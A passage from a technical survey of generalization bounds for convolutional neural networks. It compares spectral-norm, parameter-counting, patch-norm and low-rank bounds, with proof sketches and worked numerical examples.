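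The improvement from 6.2% to 5.3% amounts to 90 of the 10,000 test images, and the comparison covers one architecture and one dataset. It also provides little evidence about the generalization bounds. Lowering the norms from at least 2.5 to 0.5 would reduce a product over 30 layers by a factor of about 10²¹, which is vastly larger than the change in the error. The network also used batch normalization, which rescales each channel after the convolution to a standard spread and then multiplies it by a trainable factor, so training can restore the scale that clipping removes.

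For this reason, Sedghi and colleagues repeated the test without batch normalization. They trained networks with 150 combinations of clipping level, learning rate, batch size and learning-rate schedule. Clipping improved the best result and made the test error less sensitive to the other settings. Clipping also helped in a similar search with batch normalization, so neither technique makes the other redundant.

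The exact spectral norm may not be essential for this benefit. Sedghi and colleagues got the same best accuracy when they clipped the singular values of the reshaped kernel instead. But the exact method was faster on a graphics processor. When both methods clipped at every step, it took 11,004 seconds for 10,000 training batches, compared with 14,490 for the reshaped kernel.

Later methods control the norm more precisely. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, clipped all the layers of an 18-layer residual network to norms very close to the target of 1. Delattre and colleagues (2023) added a penalty to the training objective for every layer whose norm exceeded 1. Over 10 runs on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ResNet18 rose from 93.32% to 93.48%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. On ImageNet,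 it rose from 69.76% to 70.77%. A different penalty, from Grishina and colleagues, raised the accuracy of ResNet18 from 73.84% to 74.99% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and that of a 34-layer network on ImageNet from 73.37% to 73.51%. Limiting the spectral norms tends to improve accuracy, but by about one percentage point at most.

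## Bounds that count the distinct parameters

A bound that counts the kernels' distinct weights avoids the inflated norms of op(K). In *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Long and Sedghi (2019) proved such a bound, in which the product of the layers' spectral norms appears only inside a logarithm.

### The theorem of Long and Sedghi

Their basic setting is a network of L convolutional layers, each with k by k kernels and c channels, so W = Lk²c². The activation functions have Lipschitz constant 1 and never lengthen a vector, as with the ReLU. The output is a single score, the inner product of the last feature map with a fixed vector of length 1. Every input has length at most 1, and the matrix op(K₀) of every initial kernel K₀ has spectral norm 1.

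The distance from initialization is the sum over layers of the spectral norms of op(K) − op(K₀). The hypothesis class contains all networks for which this sum is at most β. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant λ in the score. For the ramp loss with threshold γ, λ is 1/γ.

For β of at least 5, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

loss on new data ≤ loss on the training data + C √((W(β + ln λ) + ln(1/δ))/n),

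where C is an unspecified constant. For smaller β, the capacity term is C × βλ√(W/n), which goes to zero as the trained kernels approach the initial ones.

The theorem also has a version for networks that fit the training data almost perfectly. This version multiplies the training loss by a factor slightly above 1 and adds a term of order W(β + ln(λn))/n, without the square root. With a hundred times as many examples as weights, W/n is 0.01 while √(W/n) is 0.1.

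β is unknown before training, so Long and Sedghi apply the theorem to β = 5, 10, 20 and so on at once and use the smallest value that fits the trained network. This at most doubles β and adds a tiny term to the bound.

### The proof

**Changing one kernel.** Take two networks that differ only in layer j, where one has the kernel K and the other K̃. As in the proof for plain networks, the layers below can lengthen the input, and the layers above can stretch the difference that arises in layer j, by at most the product of their spectral norms. The input has length at most 1, so the score changes by at most

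(product of the spectral norms of all layers except j) × (spectral norm of op(K) − op(K̃)).

**Limiting the product.** Layer i started with spectral norm 1 and moved by βᵢ, so its norm is now at most 1 + βᵢ. For a fixed total β, the product of these factors over all L layers is largest when every layer has moved equally far, which gives (1 + β/L)^L ≤ e^β. With ten layers and β = 2, the product is at most 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2, and e² ≈ 7.4.

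**Changing all kernels.** Moving all the layers together in many small steps and adding up the changes shows that the loss changes by at most λe^β times the distance between the two sets of kernels. This works because every intermediate network stays within about β of the initial kernels. Replacing the layers one at a time would give the larger factor e^(2β), because a network with some layers from each set can lie as far as 2β from the initial kernels.

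**Covering the class.** The allowed kernels form a ball of radius β in a space with W dimensions. To bring every loss within ε of a representative, the representatives need to lie within r = ε/(λe^β) of every point in the ball. Place as many points as possible in the ball so that any two are more than r apart. Every other point of the ball is then within r of one of them, since otherwise there would be room for one more. Balls of radius r/2 around the points do not overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius β + r/2. Volume grows with the W-th power of the radius, so there are at most ((β + r/2)/(r/2))^W points, which is at most (3β/r)^W if r ≤ β. In terms of ε,

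N(ε) ≤ (3Q/ε)^W with Q = βλe^β, and so ln N(ε) ≤ W × (β + ln(3βλ/ε)).

**From the cover to the gap.** Long and Sedghi use a theorem by Giné and Guillou here, because the standard use of Dudley's integral would give a term proportional to Q instead of its logarithm. But Dudley's integral also works if it stops at radius 1. Beyond that radius a single function covers the whole class, because all losses lie between 0 and 1. The covering number above holds for the largest difference over all inputs, so the integral becomes

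(12/√n) × (integral from 0 to 1 of √(W ln(3Q/r)) dr) ≤ 12 √(W(1 + ln 3Q)/n).

The bound on the gap contains twice this complexity. As long as 3Q is at least 1, the capacity term is therefore at most

24 √(W(1 + β + ln(3βλ))/n),

which gives the theorem's square-root form with an explicit constant. If Q is small, all functions in the class lie close together and the integral can stop much earlier, at a radius proportional to Q. This gives the term βλ√(W/n).

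*Sample complexity bounds for categorical Markov random fields via Discrete Diffusions* (2026) uses the same method to cover networks with shared weights. It places a grid on the distinct weights and bounds how much changing them can change the function.

### Why the norms enter a logarithm and the image size drops out

If the layers can stretch an error by a factor of e^β, the grid of kernels has to be finer by the same factor. This multiplies the number of grid points per weight by e^β, which adds β per weight to ln N(ε). In the cover for plain networks, ln N(ε) grows in proportion to 1/ε², so the same stretch multiplies it by e^(2β).

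The two covers are linked by two ways of counting the same averages. The cover for plain networks uses averages of m picks from a list of D simple matrices, which gives at most D^m outcomes. Since the order of the picks does not matter and each matrix is picked between 0 and m times, there are also at most (m + 1)^D outcomes. The logarithms of these limits are m ln D and D ln(m + 1). Because m grows with the square of the norms, the first has the norms outside the logarithm and the number of weights inside, and the second has the reverse. The limits are about equal when m = D.

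Ledent and colleagues (2019) use this calculation to argue that no single bound of this type can have both advantages. But the 2025 work by Ledent and colleagues on low-rank networks gives an intermediate bound for convolutional layers. In it, ln N(ε) grows like (1/ε)^(2p/(2+p)), where p sets how the bound measures the singular values of the weight matrices. As p approaches 0, so does the exponent, and the bound behaves like a parameter count.

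The image size d does not enter the bound through the number of weights, the spectral norms or the norm of the input. W counts each kernel weight once. The spectral norm of op(K) has an upper bound that does not depend on d, as the previous section showed. The theorem assumes that the whole input has norm at most 1.

Image size can affect the bound for real networks in two ways. If pixel values stay on the same scale, doubling an image's side length doubles its Euclidean length. Long and Sedghi's more general theorem allows inputs of length χ, but χ appears only in the logarithm, so doubling the side adds only ln 2 to the term that multiplies W. The theorem also allows trained, fully connected layers, whose weights count towards W. If such a layer reads a whole feature map, its number of weights grows with the image size. With 64 channels, 32 by 32 positions and ten class scores, it has 655,360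 weights.

The general theorem also allows initial spectral norms above 1. If they are at most 1 + ν, the factor multiplying W grows by νL, which is linear in depth.

### Identity kernels plus a constant

Long and Sedghi compared their theorem with the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky on an example. Every initial kernel copies its input, so op(K₀) is the identity, and training adds 1/k² to every weight. Each layer then has spectral norm 1 + c, by the Fourier calculation, and the total distance is β = cL. The (2,1) norm of op(K) − op(K₀) is c^(3/2)d²/k.

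Leaving out constants, logarithms of the network's size and the confidence term, the capacity terms are

- plain-network bound: λ (c + 1)^L × √c × (d²/k) × L^(3/2) / √n
- counting bound: ck √(L(cL + ln λ)) / √n

For ten layers with k = 3, c = 64, d = 32, λ = 1 and 50,000 examples, the first is about 5 × 10²⁰ and the second is 69. The bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir is larger than both because it multiplies the layers' Frobenius norms, which are about 740 each.

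Long and Sedghi chose this example, and it favours their theorem. All the added constants have the same sign, so a constant image excites every weight at once and the spectral norms are as large as possible for changes of that size. The plain bound multiplies these norms, while the counting bound adds them. Long and Sedghi argue that the example represents a wider pattern, which holds when the initial kernels are close to the identity and the changes are of similar size.

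The plain bound can also be smaller than the counting bound. Suppose that training changes only one weight per layer, by a small amount τ, in a network with 8 by 8 feature maps, 256 channels and 3 by 3 kernels. The spectral norms stay close to 1. Both bounds are then proportional to τL^(3/2), multiplied by d² = 64 in the plain bound and by kc = 768 in the counting bound. The plain bound is therefore 12 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. The late layers of image networks typically have such small maps and many channels.

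Long and Sedghi also compared the two bounds for fully connected networks, which have no weight sharing. In their example, each layer has D units, starts from the identity and ends with spectral norm 2. Both bounds are proportional to D, but the plain bound has an extra factor of about 2^L × √L, which is about 3,200 for ten layers. Moving the norms into the logarithm therefore tightens the bound even when there are no shared weights to count once.

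### Counting one layer at a time

Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, also count weights, but they cover each layer separately and then combine the covers as in the proof for plain networks. Suppose that the kernel of one layer has Frobenius norm at most a and that the layer's input on the whole training set is the matrix Z. Then

ln N(ε) ≤ k²c² × ln(1 + 2ad‖Z‖/ε).

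The factor d appears because each weight acts at d² positions, so a change in the kernel could change the output by up to d times as much. The inequality from the previous section bounds the spectral norm of op(K) by k times that of the reshaped kernel. Using it here would replace d = 32 with k = 3 in the example.

Combining the layers puts the product of the spectral norms inside the logarithm, as in Long and Sedghi's proof. To simplify the sum, however, Lin and Zhang then use the inequality ln(1 + x) ≤ √x, which moves the product outside. For x = 10⁶, the left side is 14 and the right side is 1,000. If all L layers have the same spectral norm s and Frobenius norm a, and inputs and margin are of constant size, their bound is of order

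√(W/n) × (L × s^(L−1) × a × d)^(1/4).

For ten layers with s = 2, a = 16 and d = 32, the second factor is 40. If the logarithm were kept, it would be about 4. Ledent and colleagues (2019) attribute the spectral norms in this bound to the chaining of the layers, but chaining alone leaves them only inside the logarithm.

Even so, the fourth root makes the dependence on depth much weaker than in the plain bound. Lin and Zhang compared their bound with five earlier ones on two pretrained MobileNets, small convolutional networks for mobile devices, and theirs was the smallest. They used upper estimates of the norms instead of exact values, so the comparison also depends on the quality of those estimates.

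### Earlier bounds with stronger assumptions

The bound of Li, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On Tighter Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, requires the filters of each layer to have length 1 and to be orthogonal to each other. Let q be the number of weights in a filter and t the stride. There can be at most q orthogonal filters with q weights, so W is at most Lq². Each layer has spectral norm √(q/t), and for inputs of length at most 1 the capacity term is of order

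min((q/t)^(L/2)/γ, 1) × √(W/n),

times the square root of a logarithm that contains the norms. If the stride equals the filter length, the patches do not overlap and every spectral norm is 1. For 3 by 3 filters with stride 1, each layer contributes a factor of 3, so ten layers contribute 59,049. The minimum is then 1, because the ramp loss never exceeds 1, and what remains is a parameter count with the norms in a logarithm.

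With the same orthogonal filters, the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky grows with the full width of the layer and with L^(3/2), instead of with q and √L. But Ledent and colleagues (2019) point out that common architectures violate the assumption of unit-length filters, and that this assumption prevents the bound that relies on it from benefiting from small weights.

In their experiment with a simplified 19-layer VGG19 network trained on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues dropped the orthogonality assumption because a layer can have more filters than a filter has weights, and those filters cannot all be orthogonal. Without the factor 1/(γ√n), their bound came to 10⁴ to 10⁵, and that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky to 10⁸ to 10⁹. Dividing the smaller values by √n, with n = 50,000 training images, still leaves about 45 to 450.

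Zhou and Feng (2018), in *Understanding Generalization and Optimization Performance of Deep CNNs*, put the norms inside a logarithm a year before Long and Sedghi. Their theorem covers networks with sigmoid activation functions, which map every number into the range from 0 to 1, trained with a squared loss. Low-rank kernels reduce the number of degrees of freedom in the bound. For a layer with k = 3, c = 64 and rank 16, that number is 16 × (576 + 64 + 1) = 10,256 instead of 36,864. The bound still depends on the size of the last feature map because the network ends in a trained, fully connected layer. Lee and Raginsky (2018), in *Learning finite-dimensional coding schemes with nonlinear reconstruction maps*, proved a bound proportional to the square root of the number of filter weights for an unsupervised task, in which a network learns to reconstruct data from a short code.

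### The price of counting

The ten-layer network with k = 3 and c = 64 has W = 10 × 9 × 64² = 368,640 weights. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, √(W/n) is 2.7, so a bound of this form is vacuous even without constants or norms. With the explicit constant of 24, β = 1 and λ = 10, the capacity term is about 150 and would fall below 1 only with more than a billion training images. The bound also grows with the number of channels, but the generalization gap Long and Sedghi measured on CIFAR-10 stayed almost flat as they widened their network.

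Counting parameters more carefully cannot reduce these bounds much. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, used the fact that different weights can give the same function. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU channel and halving all the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged, so each hidden channel has one redundant degree of freedom. For convolutional and residual networks with a fixed limit on every weight, they proved that the covering number grows like (1/ε)^(W−H), where W is the number of distinct parameters and H is the number of hidden ReLU channels, and that this exponent is the best possible.

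In the ten-layer network, H is at most 640, or 0.17% of W. Reordering the 64 channels of a layer also leaves the function unchanged, so Deng and colleagues divide the covering number by the number of possible orders. This lowers ln N(ε) by about 2,050 in total, out of hundreds of thousands or more. A much smaller cover at fine radii therefore requires a smaller class of networks.

Ledent and colleagues (2019) raise three objections to counting weights. The first is that Long and Sedghi's bound remains of order √(W/n) even when the trained weights are arbitrarily close to the initial ones. This is true of the square-root form, but the form for small β vanishes at initialization. For the ten-layer network and λ = 10, however, βλ√(W/n) is below 1 only if β is less than 0.037.

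Their second objection concerns pruning. If training sets many weights to zero, a norm-based bound has the same value as it would for the smaller network that remains, but W still includes the zero weights.

The third concerns resolution. If we replace every pixel of an image with a 2 by 2 block of copies, and double the first layer's filter size and stride to match, the new network can compute the same functions as the old one with suitable rescaling. Ledent and colleagues argue that training would lead to the same generalization gap. But the first layer now has four times as many weights, so the counting bound is larger.

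## Bounds that use the norm of each filter once

A norm-based bound can avoid the drawbacks of counting weights if its norm includes each filter once instead of once per position. Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues proved such a bound in *Norm-Based Generalisation Bounds for Deep Multi-Class Convolutional Neural Networks*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021. Its 2019 preprint came out on the same day as Long and Sedghi's.

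### One linear problem for all patches

Each output of a convolutional layer is the inner product of a filter with a patch of the layer's input. Suppose a layer has two filters, (v₁, v₂) and (u₁, u₂), and one of the patches is (3, 4). The two outputs at this position are 3v₁ + 4v₂ and 3u₁ + 4u₂. The first is also the inner product of the single weight vector (v₁, v₂, u₁, u₂) with the data point (3, 4, 0, 0), and the second is the inner product of the same weight vector with (0, 0, 3, 4).

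Ledent and colleagues do this for the whole layer. They join all the filters into one weight vector and create a data point for each combination of training image, patch and output channel. Each data point contains the patch in the block for its output channel and zeros elsewhere. The norm of the weight vector is the Frobenius norm of the kernel, which includes every weight once, and each data point has the same norm as its patch.

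This construction uses each weight once but increases the number of data points. With 50,000 images, 1,024 positions and 64 output channels, the linear problem has about 3.3 billion data points, so the construction is useful only if the covering number hardly depends on how many there are.

### Why the number of patches enters only through a logarithm

The cover for plain networks measures distance by the sum of squared errors over all outputs, which grows with the number of outputs. A cover in the maximum norm instead requires every output to lie within ε of its representative. Ledent and colleagues take such a cover for linear functions from a 2002 theorem by Tong Zhang. The following argument is shorter than Zhang's and gives different constants, but it shows where the logarithm comes from.

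Let the weight vector α have length at most a, and let there be J data points of length at most P. Start with the vector v = 0 and look for a data point x at which v and α disagree by more than ε. If there is one, add (ε/P²)x to v or subtract it, whichever reduces the disagreement, and repeat. Each step changes the squared distance between v and α by less than

−2(ε/P²) × ε + (ε/P²)² × P² = −ε²/P².

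The squared distance is at most a² at the start and can never be negative, so the procedure stops after at most a²P²/ε² steps. At that point v agrees with α to within ε on every data point. The choices made along the way determine v, and each step has only 2J options, a data point and a sign. Therefore

ln N(ε) ≤ (a²P²/ε²) × ln(2J + 1).

The logarithm is 11.5 for J = 50,000 and 22.6 for J = 3.3 billion, so including every patch and every output channel only doubles ln N(ε).

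For a network with several layers, Ledent and colleagues need a slightly different cover, because the errors of all channels together affect the next layer. They cover each filter j separately, with its own radius εⱼ. If aⱼ is the length of filter j, the logarithms of the covering numbers add up to Σⱼ aⱼ²P²/εⱼ², times a logarithm. The total error at each position is at most ε if the εⱼ² add up to ε². Making εⱼ² proportional to aⱼ minimizes the first sum, which becomes a²P²/ε², where a = Σⱼ aⱼ is a (2,1) norm in which each group is a whole filter. For the kernel with all entries equal to 1/9 from the earlier example, a is 171, while the (2,1) norm of op(K) is about 175,000.

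### The theorem for whole networks

The theorem covers networks with convolutional layers, ReLU activations and max-pooling, followed by a fully connected last layer. For each convolutional layer i, let aᵢ be the sum over its filters of the distance between the filter and its reference weights, and let wᵢ be the number of positions in the feature map after pooling. For the last layer, let F be the Frobenius distance from the reference weights and r the largest Euclidean norm of a row, which holds the weights of one class. Let B be the length of the longest training image. In its simplified form, the theorem has a capacity term of order

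B × (T₁^(2/3) + … + T_L^(2/3))^(3/2) / (γ√n), where

- Tᵢ = aᵢ × √wᵢ × r × (product of the spectral norms of the other convolutional layers), for i < L
- T_L = F × s₁ × … × s_{L−1}

up to constants and logarithms. This is the formula of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky with aᵢ√wᵢ in place of bᵢ and a better treatment of the last layer. If 100 classes have weight vectors of equal length r, the Frobenius norm of the last layer is 10r, while the (2,1) norm in the plain bound is 100r.

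The factor √wᵢ arises because the cover controls the error at each position separately, while the spectral norms of the later layers bound how much those layers can amplify the Euclidean norm of the error over the whole feature map. If the error at each of w positions has norm at most ε, the error over the whole map has norm at most √w × ε.

Max-pooling reduces w without increasing the error, because if all values in a pooling window are within εⱼ of their approximations, so is their maximum. For a 32 by 32 feature map without pooling, aᵢ is 1,024 times smaller than the (2,1) norm of op(K), but the factor √w is 32, so the net reduction is a factor of 32. The net reduction is 64 with 2 by 2 pooling and 1,024 with pooling over the whole map.

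These savings do not affect the product of the spectral norms. In Long and Sedghi's example, built from identity kernels plus a constant, the plain bound for ten layers was about 5 × 10²⁰. Dividing it by 32 leaves about 1.6 × 10¹⁹, compared with 69 for the bound based on the number of parameters.

The full theorem also uses local connectivity. The simplified form bounds the norm of layer i's input by B × s₁ × … × s_{i−1}. The full form replaces this product with Pᵢ₋₁, the largest Euclidean norm of any patch that layer i receives on the training images. If all entries of a 32 by 32 map have similar size, the norm of a 3 by 3 patch is about 3/32 of the norm of the whole map.

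A new image could, however, produce a longer patch than any training image. Ledent and colleagues therefore use a loss that also equals 1 when some hidden patch is more than twice as long as the limit set from the training data. For layer i, this replaces the factor (product of the later spectral norms)/γ with the largest of the ratios

(product of the spectral norms of layers i + 1 to u) / P_u,

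where u runs over layer i and all later layers, and P_L stands for γ. A hidden layer with very small activations can therefore make the bound large even if the final margin is comfortable.

Graf and colleagues restate the simplified theorem, replacing B with the length of the longest patch in the input images. This replacement is justified only for the first layer. Spectral norms limit the length of whole feature maps, and a layer can move values from several distant patches into one, so deeper layers need the measured lengths used in the full theorem.

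Using the patch norm also addresses the objection about resolution that Ledent and colleagues raised against counting parameters. Replacing each pixel with a 2 by 2 block of copies doubles the Euclidean norm of every patch, and spreading each filter weight evenly over the four copies halves the norm of the filter, so their product stays the same.

The explicit constants are large. When the limits on the norms are fixed in advance, the capacity term is

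(1536/√n) × ln(n) × √(log₂(32Γn² + 7Hn)) × (Σᵢ Tᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2),

where H is the largest number of units in a layer before pooling, Γ is a product of norms and layer sizes, and the Tᵢ now include the data norm and the margin. With 50,000 images, Γ = 1 and H = 65,536, the factor in front of the sum is about 450. The bound is below 100% only if the norm term is below roughly 0.002.

### A cover built from single-weight kernels

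Graf and colleagues also include each weight once, but they keep the summed squared distance and the method of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which uses Maurey's lemma to replace a weighted average of simple matrices with the average of a few matrices picked from them. The plain proof uses single-entry matrices, so building one filter takes a separate matrix for every position. Graf and colleagues instead use convolutions whose kernel has a single non-zero weight. Each one shifts input channel j by an offset q and writes the result into output channel i at all positions at once. A kernel with W weights therefore needs only 2W of them, one for each weight and sign.

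Let Z be the layer's input on all n training images and Zⱼ the part in channel j. Scale the simple convolution for the weight K(i, j, q) by b‖Z‖/‖Zⱼ‖, so that its output on the data has norm at most b‖Z‖ for every j. When K is written as a combination of these scaled convolutions, each has coefficient |K(i, j, q)| × ‖Zⱼ‖/(b‖Z‖). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the coefficients sum over j to at most ‖K(i, ·, q)‖/b. Summing over i and q gives at most the (2,1) norm of K divided by b, which is at most 1 if that norm is at most b. Maurey's lemma then applies, and the average of some m picks from the list is within b‖Z‖/√m of the layer's true output.

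A radius of ε requires m = b²‖Z‖²/ε² picks, rounded up. Graf and colleagues count the possible outcomes in the two ways described in the previous section and obtain two bounds for a single layer:

- ln N(ε) ≤ m × ln(2W)
- ln N(ε) ≤ 2W × ln(1 + m)

The first bound has the filter norms outside the logarithm, and the second has them inside it. Both hold for any stride. The second resembles Lin and Zhang's cover, but its logarithm lacks their extra factor for the number of positions.

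### Whole images or patches

In the version with the norms outside, Graf and colleagues' cover appears to be worse than Ledent and colleagues' cover, because it uses the norm of whole images. The two covers also use different weight norms. The (2,1) norm b with one group per offset is up to k times the sum a of the filter norms, and Graf and colleagues found that the ratio was close to k in a trained 11-layer network. Suppose that b = ka and that all entries of the feature map have the same size, so that the norm of a patch is k/d times that of the whole map. Then a²P² is smaller than b²B² by a factor of d², or 1,024 for d = 32.

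Without pooling, this advantage disappears when the layers are combined, because √w equals d and its square in ln N(ε) restores the factor d² that the patches saved. With pooling, part of the saving remains. The patch norm is also a maximum over all patches of all images, while ‖Z‖ averages over the images, so a few unusual images can inflate the patch norm. In the hidden layers of the 11-layer network, the data norm of Graf and colleagues was substantially smaller than the patch norm after adjusting for the spatial factor.

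Graf and colleagues compared the resulting bounds on the Rademacher complexity for two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100. In three of the four settings, the kernel covers the whole 32 by 32 image, so no weights are shared. In the fourth, a 3 by 3 kernel runs over the image and max-pooling reduces the map to a single position. The table gives geometric means over five networks. The norm part is the factor that depends on the weights and the data, without constants, logarithms or the sample size.

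| First layer | Norm part, Graf and colleagues | Norm part, Ledent and colleagues | Full bound, Graf | Full bound, Ledent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 channels, whole image | 5.8 × 10⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁶ |
| 1,024 channels, whole image | 3.8 × 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁶ | 9.4 × 10⁷ |
| 8,192 channels, whole image | 1.3 × 10⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁸ |
| 1,024 channels, 3 by 3 with pooling | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ |

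Ledent and colleagues treat the last layer better, so their bound has the smaller norm part in the narrowest network. In wider networks the first layer dominates and this advantage vanishes. With pooling, their norm part is 16 times smaller. Their full bound is still larger in every row, because its numerical constant is 768, compared with 48 for Graf and colleagues. All eight bounds are vacuous by a factor of at least several hundred thousand.

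### Norms or parameters outside the logarithm

For whole networks, Graf and colleagues again obtain one bound from each way of counting. Let C = 4B × (product of all spectral norms) × b/(sγ) be the norm term of a layer, with B the root-mean-square length of the images, and suppose that all L layers have the same C and the same number of weights, W/L. Leaving out constants and rounding, the two capacity terms are

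- norms outside: √(L × (LC)² × ln(2W/L) / n)
- parameters outside: √(L × (2W/L) × ln(1 + (LC)²) / n)

and the version with the norms outside has a further factor of about ln n. The quantities (LC)² and 2W/L simply trade places, so the better bound is the one that has the smaller of them outside the logarithm.

This explains why the two kinds of bound respond differently to distance and depth. Halving the distance b of every layer halves the bound with the norms outside the logarithm, but subtracts only up to 1.4 from the logarithm in the bound with the parameters outside. Near the initial weights, a bound of the first kind goes to zero when the norm limits do, even if the network has billions of weights. Extra depth increases this kind of bound more. Ten more layers with spectral norm 1.5 multiply C by 58, but add only about 8 to the logarithm in the other bound.

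Consider again ten layers with 3 by 3 kernels and 64 channels, so that W/L = 36,864, and let B = γ = 1. The two terms are equal at C ≈ 27. If all spectral norms are 1, this means b = 6.8, an average change of about 0.012 in each of the kernel's 576 groups of weights. The norm version is smaller only if b is below 0.18 when the spectral norms are 1.5, and below 0.013 when they are 2. A norm-based bound is therefore better only for networks that stay close to their reference weights and have spectral norms not much above 1, or for very wide networks.

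### Splitting the singular values

In their work on rank-sparse networks, Ledent and colleagues (2025) combine the two kinds of cover within a single layer.

They measure a matrix by the sum of the p-th powers of its singular values, for some p between 0 and 2. The p-th root of this sum is the Schatten p quasi-norm. At p = 2 the sum is the squared Frobenius norm, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the rank. For example, a matrix with ten singular values of 1 and 54 of 0.01 has rank 64, but at p = 0.5 the sum is 10 + 54 × 0.1 = 15.4.

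The proof cuts the singular values at a threshold τ. For a matrix with m rows and m′ columns whose sum of p-th powers is at most S, at most S/τᵖ singular values can exceed τ. These form a matrix of low rank, which has about (m + m′) × S/τᵖ free parameters, and a grid over the parameters covers it. The remaining singular values form a matrix whose squared Frobenius norm is at most τ² × min(m, m′), and Zhang's theorem covers it at a cost proportional to τ²/ε². A high threshold makes the first part cheap and the second expensive. Setting τ^(p+2) = S × ε² balances them and gives, for inputs of length at most 1 and up to logarithms,

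ln N(ε) ≤ (m + m′) × S^(2/(p+2)) × (1/ε)^(2p/(p+2)).

As p grows, small singular values matter less, but the dependence on ε becomes stronger.

The convolutional version applies this to the reshaped kernel R, which contains each weight once. Let Sᵢ be the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values of R minus its reference weights, divided by the p-th power of the layer's spectral norm sᵢ. Let G = (L/γ) × B × s₁ × … × s_L, where B is the length of the longest training image. With the same p in every layer, the capacity term is of order

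√( (L/n) × Σᵢ G^(2p/(p+2)) × Sᵢ^(2/(p+2)) × (c + k²c) × (cd²)^(p/(p+2)) )

plus a term of order √(L³/n), again up to logarithms. For the last layer, the factor cd² is 1. The theorem holds for all p at once and allows a different p in each layer, so one can choose the best values after training.

At p = 0, G and the image size drop out, and each layer contributes its rank times c + k²c, almost the same count as in Zhou and Feng's bound for low-rank kernels. With 64 channels and 3 by 3 kernels, this is no smaller than the layer's full weight count if the rank is above 57. If G is 10⁶, its factor in the sum is 3.7 at p = 0.1 and 10⁶ at p = 2, while a purely norm-based bound has G² = 10¹² instead. The result still differs from the norm-based bound at p = 2, because the factor c + k²c stays outside the logarithm.

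Ledent and colleagues (2025) motivate their focus on low rank with a theorem about linear networks, which have no activation functions. Weight decay, a standard part of training, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. When a matrix A is written as a product of L factors, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is L times the sum of the (2/L)-th powers of the singular values of A. Weight decay on a ten-layer linear network therefore acts like a penalty with p = 0.2 on the whole map. Similar results hold for networks with activation functions only under specific conditions.

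Their bound usually works best with zero as the reference, because subtracting the random initial weights would generally leave a matrix of full rank. With zero as the reference, it loses the main advantage of the norm-based bounds, which shrink as the trained weights approach the initial ones. Ledent and colleagues (2025) also note that small networks do not always have layers of low rank, and that the bounds remain vacuous for large networks unless the bounds are aggressively optimized. They leave residual networks to future work.

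### Measuring the Lipschitz constant on the data

Multiplying the spectral norms assumes that each layer stretches its input in the direction that the next layer stretches most, which need not be true. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1/3, and the next layer multiplies the first by 1/3 and the second by 3. The product of their spectral norms is 9, but together the layers leave any non-negative input unchanged.

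Near a given image, a ReLU network is a linear map, so one can compute how much the later layers actually stretch a small error at layer i. This measurement is hard to use in a proof because the stretch could be larger on new images. It could also differ between the trained network and its representative in the cover, since a small change in the weights can switch a ReLU unit on or off, which changes the linear map.

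Two papers from 2019 replace the product of spectral norms with measured quantities. Wei and Ma, in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, add the conditions on these quantities to the loss function. Their bound requires activation functions with a Lipschitz derivative, so that the linear map changes gradually. This excludes the ReLU, whose derivative jumps from 0 to 1. Nagarajan and Kolter, in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, allow the ReLU, but their bound grows with the inverse of the smallest absolute value of a preactivation, the number a unit computes before the ReLU. When this number is close to zero, a small change can switch the unit on or off.

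Ledent and colleagues (2019) adapted this technique to convolutional networks. They use a cover so fine that replacing the network with its representative switches no ReLU unit and never changes which entry in a pooling window is largest. The error then grows only by the measured factors. The required fineness depends on a quantity Eᵢ for each layer i, and the bound contains 1/Eᵢ. Eᵢ is the smallest absolute preactivation in the layer over all training images, or the smallest gap between the two largest values in a pooling window, whichever is smaller.

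1/E can be very large. A layer with 64 channels and 32 by 32 positions computes 3.3 billion preactivations on 50,000 images. If these were independent standard normal variables, the smallest would typically be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ in absolute value, and 1/E would be about 2.6 billion. By comparison, a product of 20 spectral norms equal to 2 is about a million.

A simpler option is to measure the data only in the forward pass, as the full theorem of Ledent and colleagues (2019) does with patch norms. A version of their 2025 bound also does this, replacing the spectral norms below layer i with the largest norm of any patch that the layer receives and keeping the spectral norms from layer i upwards. Neither bound depends on the smallest preactivation. Ledent and colleagues (2025) report that replacing the spectral norms in this way often tightens the bound substantially, because activations in trained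 networks are usually much smaller than the product of spectral norms allows.

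## Whether weight sharing or local connectivity does the work

The bounds in the last two sections count each weight or each filter norm once, so they rely on weight sharing. A locally connected layer keeps the small patches of a convolutional layer but gives every position its own filters. On a 32 by 32 feature map, it has 1,024 times as many weights as the convolutional layer with the same patches. Comparing the two layers separates the effect of sharing from that of locality.

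### A bound that does not use sharing

Galanti, Xu and colleagues proved a bound that has the same form for both kinds of layer in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks* (2023). Their proof adapts the peeling argument of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir.

Consider L layers with ReLU activations, where each position takes its input from a k by k patch of the layer below. The output is a single score, also computed from one k by k patch. The filters at one position form a matrix with one row per output channel. Let Fᵢ be the largest Frobenius norm among these matrices in layer i, which for a convolutional layer is the Frobenius norm of the kernel. Let ρ = F₁ × … × F_L.

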